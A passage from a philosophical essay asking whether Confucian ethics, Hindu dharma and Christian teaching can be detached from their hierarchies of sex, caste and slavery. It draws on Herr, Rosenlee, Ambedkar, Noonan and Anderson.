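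Herr's criticism does not prove that Confucian ethics needs patriarchy, and she did not say that it does. She allowed that Confucians could reinterpret *li* in a more equal way, though she thought nobody had yet done so. But a reformer can't just keep *ren* as a warm feeling and discard the rest, because people practise *ren* through *li*, and the *li* they inherited usually assume that one party ranks above the other.

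About ten years later, Herr attempted the reinterpretation herself in *Confucian Family-State and Women*. She begins with Korea under the Chosŏn dynasty (1392–1910), whose founders used Zhu Xi's ritual handbooks to help build a Confucian state and organised society by male lines of descent. Upper-class men had several wives, so a law of 1413 recognised only one as the legal wife, and the other wives' sons had a lower status that kept them out of the elite. If a husband's family rejected a woman, her own family often refused to take her in.

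Herr regards this as a distortion of Confucius and Mencius. She corrects it with *shu*, Confucius's principle that one should not impose on others what one does not want oneself. Under this principle, a husband who enjoys public life and dislikes housework may not confine his wife to the house. He should find out what she prefers and agree on a fair division. Herr admits that this contradicts Mencius's idea of distinction. On her account, then, Li's proposal to go back to the founders isn't enough, because Mencius needs correcting too.

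*Shu* may not be enough to support Herr's conclusion. In the *Doctrine of the Mean*, another early Confucian text, Confucius regrets that he has not served his father as he would expect a son to serve him. He says the same about rulers, elder brothers and friends, but leaves out husbands and wives. He imagines himself in the other person's role, with its rank unchanged. A husband who reasoned this way could tell himself that if he were a wife, he would want a wise husband to lead him. To reach Herr's conclusion, he must already accept that his wife's wishes about her own life count as much as his.

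Korea's history offers some support for the view that this further premise, that women and men have an equal claim to direct their lives, has to come from outside Confucianism. Chosŏn scholars studied *shu* for five centuries and kept men's and women's spheres separate. South Korea abolished the legal position of male family head in the 2000s under a constitution that guarantees equality between the sexes. But Im Yunjidang, an eighteenth-century woman scholar, argued from Neo-Confucian premises that women have the same moral nature as men and can become sages, though she did not ask for the same roles. The idea that women had equal moral capacity could therefore arise within the tradition, but it did not by itself lead to equal standing.

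### Marriage as friendship

In *Confucianism and Women* (2006), Rosenlee changes the marital role itself, rejecting the old comparison of husband and wife with ruler and minister and modelling marriage on friendship. Friendship is already one of the five relations, it has no necessary connection with sex, and its purpose in Confucian thought is to make both friends better people. She describes a later book, *Confucian Feminism* (2024), in a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *Is it Possible to be a Feminist and a Confucian Without Marginalization*. In the book, her first task is to undo the boundary between inner and outer spheres, so that couples can arrange the housework as they like. The model includes same-sex couples. She sees no need for an exactly equal split, since friends do not keep track of who does more.

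Rosenlee keeps hierarchy, however. Stephen Angle, who works on Confucian political philosophy, quotes her 2006 book in a blog post, *Is Confucian Feminism So Easy?* She starts from "inequality based on ability or moral authority" and calls deference to social superiors essential to the continuity of the tradition. But social superiors don't always have more ability or moral authority. A teacher usually knows more than a student, but an old person may be no more able or virtuous than a young one. If the young should defer anyway, the reason must be something else, such as the need to pass on what earlier generations knew.

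One reader of Angle's post doubted that any real hierarchy can stay free of bias about sex, race and class, and added that people at the top enjoy being there and want to stay. Rosenlee replied that hierarchy often brings oppression in practice but does not imply it, and that a philosopher's job is to describe the ideal. This answers the objection that hierarchy implies oppression, but not the reader's doubt about real hierarchies.

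Another reader asked what feminists would gain, since Confucians who drop the ranking of the sexes and defend ranking by ability are no longer talking about women in particular. Rosenlee's best answer is that Confucians never treated care as a private matter for women. Mencius held that a good ruler attends first to widows, widowers, orphans and the childless, and the later Confucian Xunzi wanted the state to support disabled people and give them work suited to their abilities. Aristotle's modern followers have had to add such duties to his ethics.

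### Hierarchy without domination

Authority over people becomes domination, as many political philosophers use the word, when a superior can interfere in their lives at will and they have no effective way to object or leave. Confucians did give subordinates a way to object, called remonstrance. They held that a minister, child or wife who sees a superior doing wrong should tell him so.

What people could do when their advice was ignored depended greatly on their role. Herr reports that a minister could leave a ruler who had rejected good advice three times, and that Mencius regarded a king who did not act like one as a mere "fellow". A friend could end the friendship. A child whose parents had refused to listen three times had to follow them, wailing loudly. In the *White Tiger Hall*, a Han text quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a wife should remonstrate with her husband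 but may not leave him if he will not listen. He could send her away on any of seven grounds, including jealousy, a long illness and having no sons.

Confucians therefore knew how to limit a superior's power, but they gave wives less of this protection than ministers. A reformer could grant a wife the minister's right to leave, which would reduce the domination even if her husband still led. Rosenlee gives up the comparison between wives and ministers that would support this, partly because she thinks ministers serve under something like a contract and wives do not. Tu Weiming, a Confucian philosopher whom Herr cites, holds that marriage does rest on a contract and can therefore end. A wife would also need to be able to use the right, and a Chosŏn woman whose parents refused to take her in had nowhere to go.

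Daniel Bell and Wang Pei defend hierarchy more generally in *Just Hierarchy* (2020). They think ranking between friends and relatives can be just if the roles shift over time, as when grown children take charge of the parents who once looked after them. Herr suggested something similar in 2003 about benefactors and beneficiaries who can change places. This condition permits much of Confucian family life but excludes traditional marriage, because the wife never got to lead.

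Authority can also be limited to particular matters. A reader of *Is Confucian Feminism So Easy?* quoted John Locke's remark that a general may condemn a deserter to death but may not take a penny of his property. Similarly, a student who defers to a teacher about calligraphy need not defer about whom to marry. General deference to "social superiors", which Rosenlee wants to keep, is harder to limit, although she denies that any Confucian text gives superiors absolute power in all areas of life.

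### One marriage, three changes

The *Record of Rites* describes a marriage in which the husband leads and works outside the household, while the wife follows and works inside it.

If marital roles are first separated from sex, as Van Norden's view allows, either spouse may take either role, and most Confucian advice about marriage still applies. The couple would no longer marry to give the husband's ancestors male heirs, but Herr argues that the family matters because children learn *ren* there, which does not require a male line. Xunzi is harder to accommodate, because he held that human beings differ from animals by making distinctions, and one of his examples is that animals have male and female but no distinction between man and woman. A reformer can reply that the capacity to make distinctions is what matters and that this was a poor example of it. The marriage is still recognisably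 Confucian, but one spouse remains subordinate.

Without the ranking, one spouse would run the household, the other would work outside, and neither would lead. The wedding rite offers some support for this, since the groom shows the bride respect by doing a servant's job, handing her the strap to help her into the carriage. Mencius's norm for husband and wife is also distinction, not obedience, though he recommended compliance elsewhere. Arguably this version is closer to the five relations than Dong's three bonds were. But it would be hard to sustain, because the spouse who stays at home has no income or position of their own, so the other will probably end up making the decisions.

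The final step is to remove the fixed role and let the couple divide the work as they choose. Mencius's norm of distinction is then gone, and Rosenlee replaces it with the norm of friendship. She preserves a lot, including mutual moral improvement and the family as the place where care begins. But marriage becomes a kind of friendship and no longer has a norm of its own. Her model also contains a tension, because a Confucian may abandon a friend who refuses to be good, while she describes marriage as a commitment until death.

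One contributor to *Confucianism and Sexism* was fairly sure that the early Confucians would have rejected even a gender-neutral version of their teaching. Haines thought it more interesting to ask what they would say after reading an accurate pamphlet on the abilities of women and men, though any answer would be speculation. The pamphlet might not have changed their views much if their arrangement of roles did not depend on a belief about women's abilities.

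The third marriage can still be Confucian if the spouses treat it as a role, with duties they did not invent and that are meant to make them better people, but not if they see it only as an agreement that suits them both. Even so, a reformer who defends this marriage has replaced one of Mencius's five norms. The separability claim requires the tradition's principles to remain intact, and here they are recognisable but changed.

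### Are good roles and good character enough?

Some Confucians doubt that people can reform roles using only the guidance the roles provide. In the symposium *How Would Feminist Concerns Fare in the Debate between Confucian Role Ethics* (Angle, Mattice and colleagues, 2023), Ann Pang-White disputes Roger Ames's view that roles such as mother or neighbour guide people better than abstract virtues do. She objects that powerful people decide what the roles are, so women need a standard for criticising the role of wife. She finds that standard in virtues such as righteousness.

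The virtues need revising as well. Pang-White discusses chastity, filial care and obedience, which some feminists consider "burdened" virtues in Tessman's sense, and asks which aspects are oppressive and which could be virtues for both sexes. The word for chastity, *zhen*, originally meant being correct and firm. She counts 111 uses in the main text of the *Book of Changes*, one of the oldest Chinese classics, and only five of them give advice specifically to women. She concludes that later writers turned a virtue for everyone into a special demand on wives. The early uses are good evidence that the demand was not original. But if *zhen* goes back to meaning firmness, she may have recovered a different virtue rather than reforming chastity.

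Filial duty needs at least as much revision. Mencius called having no descendants the worst way to fail one's parents, which helps explain why a husband could divorce a wife who had no sons. In her later chapter, Herr lets people remain unmarried if they fulfil their duties to parents and relatives, and she asks parents to do more to earn their children's affection.

In the symposium, Angle asks whether even a modernised ethics of roles and virtues can meet feminist concerns. The discussion under his blog post suggests one reason for doubt. He wrote there that Confucianism is in some ways "systematically blind" to oppression, and he thinks Confucians must learn to criticise unjust social structures. Suppose two spouses are good friends and either would gladly do the housework, but employers pay men more and the couple can find nobody to look after their baby. They may reasonably decide that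 the wife should stay at home. Neither has behaved badly, but if most couples decide the same way, women will be back in the inner sphere.

Herr proposes that the state support families with young children so that women can take part in public life. She bases this on the Confucian view that rulers should care for the people as parents would. But Confucian rulers accepted that duty for centuries without concluding that they owed women a life outside the household.

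## Can dharma be separated from caste?

Sanskrit writers distinguished the duties that everyone has from those that come with a person's station. Caste seems to belong only to the duties of station, so perhaps a Hindu reformer can drop those and keep the rest. A Confucian reformer seems to have a harder task, because nearly every duty in Confucian ethics belongs to a role, and changing the roles changes most of the ethics.

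### Common and particular duties

The duties common to all four varnas are called *sādhāraṇa-dharma*. The *Laws of Manu*, a Sanskrit code roughly two thousand years old, sums them up as not injuring living beings, telling the truth, not stealing, purity and control of the senses. The *Arthashastra*, an ancient manual of government, has a similar list that includes compassion and forbearance. Hardly anyone today would object to these duties, except perhaps to purity. Purity can mean honesty or cleanliness, but people have also used the idea to justify untouchability.

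The particular duties, *viśeṣa-dharma*, vary with a person's sex, stage of life and, above all, varna. A student should study and remain celibate, a householder should marry and raise children, and a Kshatriya should fight. The argument about caste concerns these duties, because nobody proposes to give up shared duties such as truthfulness.

But common and particular duties can conflict. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, a dialogue within the epic *Mahabharata*, the warrior Arjuna does not want to kill his relatives and teachers in battle. The god Krishna tells him, among other things, that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well, and Arjuna fights. Wendy Doniger, a historian of religion, has discussed a story in which a race of demons takes up non-injury, truthfulness and the other common duties. The demons become so radiant that they outshine the sun, and the sun god brings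 down their city because they have abandoned the duty proper to demons. In both stories a common duty gives way to a particular one. A reformer who removes the duties of station therefore changes the common duties too, because they lose some of their exceptions.

### What varna meant in the law codes

Ambedkar collected much of the evidence about varna in *Philosophy of Hinduism*, a typescript published after his death in *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar Writings and Speeches*. Under Manu's rules, a Kshatriya who slandered a Brahmin paid a fine of a hundred *panas*, a Vaishya paid a hundred and fifty or two hundred, and a Shudra was whipped. A Brahmin paid fifty for slandering a Kshatriya, twenty-five for a Vaishya and twelve for a Shudra. Manu let people enslave only Shudras, and he let a man marry only a woman from his own varna or a lower one. Boys of the upper three varnas received a sacred thread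 and studied the Vedas, the oldest scriptures. Shudras and women could imitate some of the household rites, but without the Vedic verses.

Ambedkar observes, oddly but correctly, that unrestricted slavery would have threatened the caste system, because an untouchable could then have owned a Brahmin. He also admits that people did not always follow the code. Members of the upper varnas became slaves too, and a later lawgiver, Narada, responded by forbidding anyone to own a slave from a higher varna, unless the slave had violated the duties of his own caste.

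Varna affected the common duties as well. Everyone had to avoid killing, but the penance for killing a virtuous Kshatriya was a quarter of that for killing a Brahmin. For a Vaishya it was an eighth, and for a dutiful Shudra a sixteenth. Everyone had to tell the truth, but Manu excused a false oath that protected a Brahmin. Manu's common duties certainly covered all four varnas, whereas Kant's readers disagree about whether his general words covered everyone. But someone who wants to keep only Manu's common duties also has to correct the unequal penances and the exception for false oaths.

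That correction is not difficult, and some Hindus have made it. Arvind Sharma, a scholar of religion, has looked to the common duties as a Hindu basis for human rights. Gandhi also saw truth and non-violence as the essence of Hinduism, but he kept the hereditary callings. Ambedkar thought that kindness could not make up for them. In his reply to Gandhi in *Annihilation of Caste*, he compared a high-caste man to an arms manufacturer who, however good his character, will not sell shells that fail to explode. A slave may have a better or a worse master, he wrote, but "there cannot be a good master", because the relationship itself is wrong.

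This is a good reply to anyone who keeps the stations and asks people to behave well in them, but it does not affect Sharma's proposal, which doesn't need the stations. A critic could say instead that little of dharma remains in the proposal, since Buddhists and Jains have very similar lists of duties and most other traditions condemn lying and theft. The common duties survive the loss of caste, but they did not distinguish dharma from other ethics.

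### Varna by worth

Dayananda Saraswati, who founded the Arya Samaj in 1875, wanted to keep the four varnas (social classes) but change how people entered them. In *Satyarth Prakash* ("The Light of Truth"), he proposed that examiners assign people to a varna by their qualities and conduct, women at sixteen and men at twenty-five. If a couple's child was assigned to a different varna, the authorities would give them someone else's child who belonged in theirs.

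Reformers who read varna this way rely on Krishna's statement in the *Gita* that he created the four varnas according to qualities and actions. He does not mention birth there. They can also cite a scene in the *Mahabharata* in which King Yudhishthira tells a serpent that a truthful and generous Shudra is no Shudra, and that a Brahmin without these virtues is no Brahmin. But Krishna also says that people's qualities arise from their own nature, and traditional commentators generally thought that a person's birth reflected that nature. The reformers and their opponents therefore disagree about whether "qualities" are something an examiner can discover or something people are born with.

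Besides objecting to the old names, Ambedkar asked how anyone would compel people who owed their status to birth to give it up, and pointed out that reformers would have to destroy caste before they could introduce varna by worth. He also argued that every individual combines too many tendencies to fit into one of four classes, or of any small number. He thought Plato had made the same mistake when he sorted citizens into labourers, soldiers and lawgivers according to whether appetite, courage or reason was strongest in them. Ambedkar added that four varnas had become four thousand castes, which he took as proof that the classification was impossible. This last point is weak, because castes are hereditary, and their number does not show what would happen if examiners sorted people by ability.

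Ambedkar also objected that people would leave their assigned class unless someone punished them for it. In the *Ramayana*, a Sanskrit epic, King Rama kills Shambuka, a Shudra who practises austerities reserved for the higher varnas. Ambedkar wrote that readers who blame Rama have misunderstood the story, because a king whose realm rests on varna has to enforce it. A defender could answer that every society penalises people who practise medicine without a licence. Ambedkar himself wanted the state to examine Hindu priests and punish anyone who officiated without a permit, and he told the Arya Samaj that this merely applied their own principle of worth. But a medical licence only restricts who may treat patients. Someone who fails the examination may still read medical books, carry a weapon, grow rich or try again.

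Ambedkar also accused the reformers of forgetting women. If a wife takes her husband's varna, he argued, her station does not depend on her worth, and if she has her own, Hindus must accept women priests and women soldiers. Dayananda had in fact provided for women's examinations, but Ambedkar was probably right that few of his followers would have welcomed the result.

Ambedkar's most important objection would hold even if the examiners never made a mistake. Some defenders described the Shudra as a ward, who need not study, trade or fight because the other three varnas do these things for him. Ambedkar called this "neither fool-proof nor knave-proof". A Shudra misled by a Brahmin cannot read the text for himself, and one robbed by a Kshatriya has no weapon. People can depend on one another for many things, but everyone needs some education and some means of defence. This objection applies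 to any system that gives one group all the learning or all the arms, however it chooses that group's members.

Sant Ram, who belonged to the society that had invited and then rejected Ambedkar's speech, wrote to Gandhi that the distinction between ideal varna and actual caste was too subtle for most people, who would hear a respected leader praising varna and conclude that caste was all right.

### Duty and circumstances

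The philosopher Bimal Krishna Matilal found something more useful in the particular duties. One of the moral dilemmas in the *Mahabharata* that interested him is the story of Kaushika, a hermit who has vowed always to tell the truth. When bandits ask him where their victims have fled, he tells them, and he goes to hell for it. On this reading, following dharma means noticing who is asking, why, and what will happen next. A reformer can then understand particular duty as attention to circumstances, without reference to varna.

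The poet and scholar A. K. Ramanujan describes this habit of thought in *Is There an Indian Way of Thinking?* (1989), which contrasts rules that depend on context with rules meant to hold everywhere. To show how far Manu is from Kant, he quotes Manu's fines for slander, which Ambedkar quotes as proof of inequality. Both are right about the passage, because the fine depends on the varna of the slanderer and of the person slandered.

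Attention to context therefore excludes caste only if the reformer can say which facts about a person are relevant. A judge who asks whether the slanderer was provoked and one who asks whether he is a Shudra are both considering the circumstances. The reformer also needs the premise that birth gives nobody's interests more weight. Kaushika's story does not establish this, just as the Confucian principle of *shu* did not by itself establish that wives had an equal claim to direct their lives.

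### Did colonial rule make caste what it is?

Another argument for separability is the historian Nicholas Dirks's claim, in *Castes of Mind* (2001), that caste as people now know it is largely a product of British rule. Before that, a person's identity also depended on temple, village, region and king, in ways that varied from place to place. In 1772 the British governor Warren Hastings decided that courts should apply the Sanskrit law books to Hindus in matters such as marriage and inheritance. This gave texts like Manu's an authority they had often lacked. From the 1870s, census officials counted castes across the country, and in 1901 the census commissioner Herbert Risley had them ranked by social precedence, which set off thousands of petitions from groups seeking a higher rank.

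There is good evidence that caste existed before British rule, and Dirks did not claim that the British invented it out of nothing. In *Merchants of Virtue* (2022), the historian Divya Cherian used eighteenth-century records from Marwar, a kingdom in western India, to show that officials separated "untouchables" from other Hindus at the request of merchants and Brahmins. Ambedkar reported that under the Peshwas, the Brahmin rulers of Poona until 1818, untouchables had to carry a broom to sweep away their footprints and a pot to spit in. In a 2013 study of the DNA of Indian groups, Moorjani and colleagues found that widespread mixing between populations gave way to marriage within groups about nineteen hundred years ago. This shows that marriage barriers are far older than the census, though genetic evidence cannot show which groups ranked above others.

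The colonial argument counts against the idea that Hindus always lived by Manu's code. It gives much less support to the claim that dharma can be separated from caste, because the code long predates the British, even if Hastings made its rules more widely enforceable.

### Rules, justice and utility

Ambedkar's case against dharma as a whole began with a distinction between rules and principles, which he took almost word for word from John Dewey, his teacher at Columbia University. He thought religion must consist mainly of principles because acting on even a mistaken principle involves a responsible decision, which obeying even a good rule does not.

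Ambedkar then claimed that the Vedas and Smritis contained no universal principles, or that if they did, these did not govern Hindus' lives. Manu's list of common duties makes the first claim hard to maintain, but the second is more plausible. Ambedkar observed that Hindus broke caste rules on railway journeys and otherwise kept them, apparently without asking why a duty they could suspend on a train was a duty at all. The texts made this easier by providing rites of expiation. He also wanted Hindus to call these rules law, because people expect laws to change but don't expect a religion to.

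In *Philosophy of Hinduism*, Ambedkar set out two tests for any religion, utility and justice. He derived them from history. In his account, ancient societies centred religion on the community and judged conduct by its utility to that community, while modern societies centre religion on the individual and judge conduct by justice. By justice he meant liberty, equality and fraternity. Sampath (2020), in *A Commentary on Ambedkar's Posthumously Published “Philosophy of Hinduism”*, points out that studies of a religion's ethics usually look for what it teaches about justice and mercy, whereas Ambedkar looked at the social order it had produced.

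On equality, Ambedkar relied on Manu's graded punishments and sacraments. On fraternity, he looked at daily life. He thought people come to feel like brothers by sharing food and attending one another's weddings and funerals, but he found that castes had separate coffee houses, maternity homes, charities and burning grounds. On utility, he argued that caste kept people out of the trades that needed them, so some starved rather than take up another caste's work. He also argued that it kept labourers from studying and taught those who did study to despise labour. It left the country's defence to one small class, and he blamed this for India's repeated defeats by invaders.

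Ambedkar concluded that Hinduism failed both tests because it centred on the Brahmins rather than on the individual or society. He thought Manu was worse than Nietzsche, who had admired Manu's code, because Nietzsche's supermen at least had to be superior, while Manu let a Brahmin keep his privileges even if he was ignorant.

If justice includes equality, an ethic that ranks people by birth fails the test of justice by definition. The orthodox would hardly deny that Manu ranked people, but they would reject the standard. The test of utility could persuade them, since they too claimed that caste was good for society. But Ambedkar partly assumed the result. He noted that John Stuart Mill saw no necessary conflict between justice and utility, and inferred that what is unjust to an individual cannot be useful to society, which doesn't follow. His evidence about caste's effect on work is better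 than his evidence about its effect on war, because armies lost for many other reasons. He also described the Maurya empire, founded in the fourth century BC, as a golden age without caste, a claim few historians would accept.

The two tests show that dharma as Manu taught it is unjust and harmful. A reformer may readily accept this, and it does not settle whether caste can be removed from dharma. To show that dharma itself is entangled with caste, Ambedkar also had to show that Manu represents the tradition.

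### Is Manu the whole of dharma?

Gandhi and the Arya Samaj both thought Ambedkar had mistaken one strand of Hinduism for all of it, though they disagreed about what the rest contained. Ambedkar expected this objection and replied that the Smritis had gradually acquired the same authority as the Vedas, until Brahmins treated contempt for them as a sin. He thought the distinction made little difference anyway, since a hymn in the Vedas already derives four unequal varnas from the body of a primal man, and in the *Gita*, which he called "Manu in a nutshell", Krishna tells people to keep to their own varna's work.

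Ambedkar overstates his case about the *Gita*. When Krishna promises to return whenever dharma declines, Ambedkar inserts an explanation that dharma here means the religion of the four varnas, although the verse has only the word "dharma". His summary also omits the book's teaching on devotion and on acting without craving the reward, which many readers value most.

Another objection was that Manu wrote law, not ethics. Ambedkar answered that Hinduism did not separate the two, and that the word dharma had meant both law and moral duty since the earliest Veda. He was right about the word but wrong to claim that the code had to remain the same for all generations. Medieval jurists listed practices, such as sacrificing cows, that earlier texts had allowed but Hindus of the present age must avoid. So the tradition could revise its rules, though not necessarily in the direction Ambedkar wanted.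 The same lists also came to forbid marriages Manu had permitted between varnas.

The Upanishads are the most promising source for Ambedkar's critics. They teach that the self in each person is one with *brahman*, the single reality behind the world. In a lecture of the 1890s, the Hindu monk Vivekananda inferred from this that nobody could claim a privilege over anyone else. That would give the reformer the missing premise that birth does not affect what a person is owed. In *Riddles in Hinduism*, published after his death, Ambedkar accepted that no doctrine could provide a stronger foundation for democracy, but asked why this one had not done so.

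Shankara, the most influential interpreter of the Upanishads, taught in about the eighth century that all selves are ultimately one. He also cited with approval the rule that a Shudra who listens to the Veda should have his ears filled with molten metal and lac. He could hold both views because he distinguished ultimate reality, where there are no varnas, from ordinary life, where there are. The doctrine of one self contradicts caste only if it applies to ordinary life, as Vivekananda thought it did. Ambedkar argued that the doctrine had not changed caste because the philosophers had wanted people to know the truth but had not taught them to love it. His critics are right that he neglected an egalitarian idea in the tradition, but he was right that this idea left caste untouched for most of the tradition's history.

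### "Do the duty of your station"

The removal test gives different results for this principle depending on how a person comes to have a station. The traditional version is:

1. Each person should do the duty of their station.
2. Birth fixes each person's station.
3. So each person should do the duties of the varna they were born into.

Without premise 2, premise 1 still stands, but nobody can act on it because people have no way to know their station. The common duties survive because they never depended on birth, though the reformer must still remove the grading of injuries by varna. If she rejects only the ranking of the varnas and keeps premise 2, as Gandhi did, she preserves most of dharma but also keeps the rule that a sweeper's son should sweep.

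Suppose instead that a person's station is the work she has chosen. A judge should refuse bribes, a soldier should not desert, and both can follow Krishna's advice to do the work well without craving the reward. This view keeps much of what people admire in the *Gita*, but not Krishna's remark that one's own duty done badly is better than another's done well, since a surgeon who operates badly should find other work. The duties also become conditional, because people can resign. And the choice has to be real. In India, people from castes that others treated as untouchable still do much of the sewer cleaning, and it would be cruel to tell them they have chosen their station.

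The third possibility is that circumstances fix a person's station from one moment to the next. The duty then falls on whoever is nearest to the drowning child, or on the daughter whose father is ill. Manu also lets circumstances affect what people should do. He tells the king to consider the place, the time and the offender's ability to pay before punishing him, and he lets a Brahmin who cannot earn a living by his own duties become a soldier or a trader. But the same code forbids a low-born man to live by a higher varna's occupation, so hardship excused only a move down. A reformer can remove that restriction if she accepts that birth does not affect what people are owed. She then has the common duties, the epic's ways of weighing them against each other, and perhaps some duties for each stage of life, but "station" now means only the situation a person is in.

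Someone raised on the *Mahabharata* might well recognise this as dharma, though someone raised on the law codes might not, because the codes mostly described fixed stations.

### Ambedkar's dhamma

Ambedkar thought it useless to tell people that scripture, correctly interpreted, did not support caste, because what mattered was how believers had understood it. He urged Hindus to reject the authority of scripture entirely, as the Buddha and Guru Nanak, the founder of Sikhism, had done. He also said in the undelivered speech that he had decided to leave Hinduism. On 14 October 1956, less than two months before his death, he became a Buddhist in Nagpur, and several hundred thousand followers converted with him. They vowed not to worship the Hindu gods and not to believe that the Buddha was an incarnation of Vishnu, a belief that would have made Buddhism a branch of Hinduism.

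In *The Buddha and His Dhamma* (1957), Ambedkar used "dhamma", the word for "dharma" in Pali, the language of the early Buddhist scriptures, to mean right relations between people rather than the duties of their station. A person living entirely alone would therefore not need it. It has no God, and morality takes God's place. It must also teach that the measure of a person is worth, not birth. The Arya Samaj had said much the same, but it kept the four classes and assigned people to them by worth, while Ambedkar rejected the classes altogether. Changing religion does not by itself end caste, which he had also found among Sikhs and Christians, but converts would at least have no sacred duty to observe it.

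Ambedkar replaced Hindu dharma with Buddhism instead of reforming it, and he revised Buddhism extensively in the process. He doubted that the Four Noble Truths, which most Buddhists regard as the Buddha's central teaching, were part of the original message, because he thought a gospel of suffering offered people no hope. He also rejected the idea that deeds in a past life explain a person's present position, because it implied that the poor deserved their poverty. A reviewer in the Buddhist journal *Maha Bodhi* complained that Ambedkar's book *The Buddha and His Dhamma* should have been called "Ambedkar and His Dhamma".

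Ambedkar decided what the Buddha had really taught by assuming that the Buddha was always rational and accepting any rational teaching as his. Gandhi had used a similar test on the Hindu scriptures, and Ambedkar had answered that ordinary believers could not tell genuine texts from false ones. Ambedkar's own followers did not have to, because he had sorted the teachings for them and put the result in a single book.

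## What happened when traditions gave up a hierarchy?

Ambedkar left Hinduism because he did not expect it to give up caste. Other traditions have repudiated a hierarchy they once defended and continued under the same name, which looks like direct evidence that ethical traditions can be detached from their hierarchies. The strength of this evidence depends on why they changed. It is good support if a tradition's own principles led its members to condemn the hierarchy. If outsiders abolished the hierarchy and theologians justified the change afterwards, the history mainly shows that a tradition can survive a change forced on it.

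### The Bible and American slavery

Before the Civil War, most American Protestants believed that the Bible was the final authority and that ordinary readers could understand it by common sense. The historian Mark Noll shows in *The Civil War as a Theological Crisis* that they still disagreed deeply about what it taught on slavery. The defenders of slavery had the simpler case, because they could cite passages that anyone with a Bible could look up. Abraham owned slaves, Leviticus let the Israelites buy slaves from neighbouring peoples and leave them to their children, and Paul told slaves to obey and sent Onesimus back to his master. Slavery's defenders could also point out that the Gospels do not record Jesus condemning it.

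Opponents of slavery needed a longer argument. Many said that the spirit of the Bible condemned what its letter allowed, but to readers who trusted the letter this sounded like a way of setting scripture aside. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison reinforced that impression because he was willing to reject any part of the Bible that supported slavery. Noll thinks that many Northerners and some Southerners felt that slavery was evil and that the Bible was somehow on their side, but could not prove it by their own method of reading. He calls the result "a crisis that only bullets, not arguments, could resolve" in a passage reproduced in *When America Believed In the Bible Alone* (2014).

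John Fee, an abolitionist minister from Kentucky, made a good reply to the biblical defense of slavery by taking the text literally. Nothing in Leviticus or Paul says that slaves should be black, so if they justified American slavery, they justified enslaving white people too. The proslavery case therefore needed a premise about race that the Bible did not supply. Most white readers ignored Fee's argument because they already took black inferiority for granted.

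The Civil War ended slavery without settling how to read the Bible. Many American Protestants still read it literally, and they condemn slavery. Their tradition survived abolition, but so did the belief in black inferiority, and white churches went on to defend segregation.

### How Catholic teaching changed

Catholics relied less on each reader's judgement, since popes and bishops interpret scripture for them, but their church repudiated slavery even later. According to Noonan's *Development in Moral Doctrine* (1993), the church taught until at least 1860 that a Catholic could, without sin, own people, take their labour without pay and sell their children, as long as he treated them humanely. It taught that freeing slaves was good but optional. The seventeenth-century bishop Bossuet wrote that condemning slavery would mean condemning the Holy Spirit, who had told slaves through Paul to remain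 as they were.

Pope Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, but the American bishop John England assured the Secretary of State that his fellow bishops did not think the condemnation applied to slavery in the United States. In 1841 Bishop Francis Kenrick wrote that even if traders had brought Africans to America unjustly, the passage of time had given the heirs of the first owners a good title. The Holy Office in Rome ruled as late as 1866 that buying and selling slaves was not contrary to natural law.

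According to Noonan, the church eventually gave up the principles that war gives the victors a right to enslave and that whoever owns a woman also owns her children. It replaced them with Paul's statement that in Christ there is neither slave nor free. This is good evidence for the separability claim, because the replacement was already in the New Testament. But it had been there for eighteen centuries, and Christians had mostly taken it to describe how people stand before God, a kind of equality that Ambedkar thought nobody found dangerous.

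Noonan does not believe that logic alone could have produced the change, since a teaching that accepted slavery did not imply freedom. He doubts that deduction would have been enough even from the command to love one's neighbour. In his account, people also needed long experience of what slavery did to slaves and masters, and they needed Montesquieu, the French revolutionaries, and Quakers, Baptists and Methodists to say what was wrong with it. The church decisively condemned slavery only after nearly every country had abolished it. Noonan dates the condemnation to a letter by Leo XIII in 1890, though he could have chosen 1888, when Leo praised emancipation in Brazil.

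Some Catholics reply that the popes had opposed slavery much earlier. Paul III, for example, forbade the enslavement of Native Americans in 1537. But Noonan points out that the same pope approved the slave traffic in Rome in 1548. He evidently thought some enslavement unjust without objecting to slavery as such. Noonan adapts John Henry Newman's theory of how doctrine develops, but Newman himself still refused in the 1860s to call slavery intrinsically evil, meaning wrong in all circumstances. John Paul II called it that in 1993. If he was right, the church had been teaching something false, which is why the theologian Finn describes the change as a reversal of doctrine.

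Catholicism remained recognisable after it rejected slavery. Its creed, sacraments and papacy did not depend on slavery, and nobody thinks that a Catholic who condemns slavery has left the church. Whether a reversal can be faithful to a tradition depends on the standard used, but Catholicism could clearly do without this hierarchy.

### What British abolition shows about moral learning

Most of the people who put pressure on the Catholic Church from outside were Christians. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has used British abolition to ask how people came to see that slavery was wrong. One of her examples is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a report on her lecture, Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade. He came to look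 back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

Anderson argues that power distorts moral judgement, as a master's interest distorts his opinion of slavery. Powerful people who merely reflect harder on their principles are likely to repeat the mistake. Petitions, boycotts and revolts can force them to hear objections they would otherwise ignore. The record of academic philosophy supports her on this point. As *Slavery's absence from histories of moral and political philosophy* (2024) notes, universities regularly taught the ethics of slavery from the sixteenth century until abolition, but the leading textbooks were very conservative on the subject even for their time.

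Anderson also thinks that people learn from trying to live differently. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats the end of slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a series of experiments, in which freed people disputed the terms of their work and so changed what others understood by freedom. In most of the British Caribbean, Parliament at first made freed people work for their former owners as "apprentices". They resisted, and the scheme ended early, in 1838. A planter could not have worked out whether apprenticeship was a kind of freedom from the belief that all people are brothers in Christ, but he could learn from the apprentices that it was not.

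British abolition is only one case, and it had causes besides Christian ideas. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the movement of the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Christians had read the same Bible for centuries, so scripture alone cannot explain why they organised against the slave trade in that decade. Christian ideas still influenced what people did. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, organised a strike at the end of 1831 that grew into a revolt, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery less than two years later.

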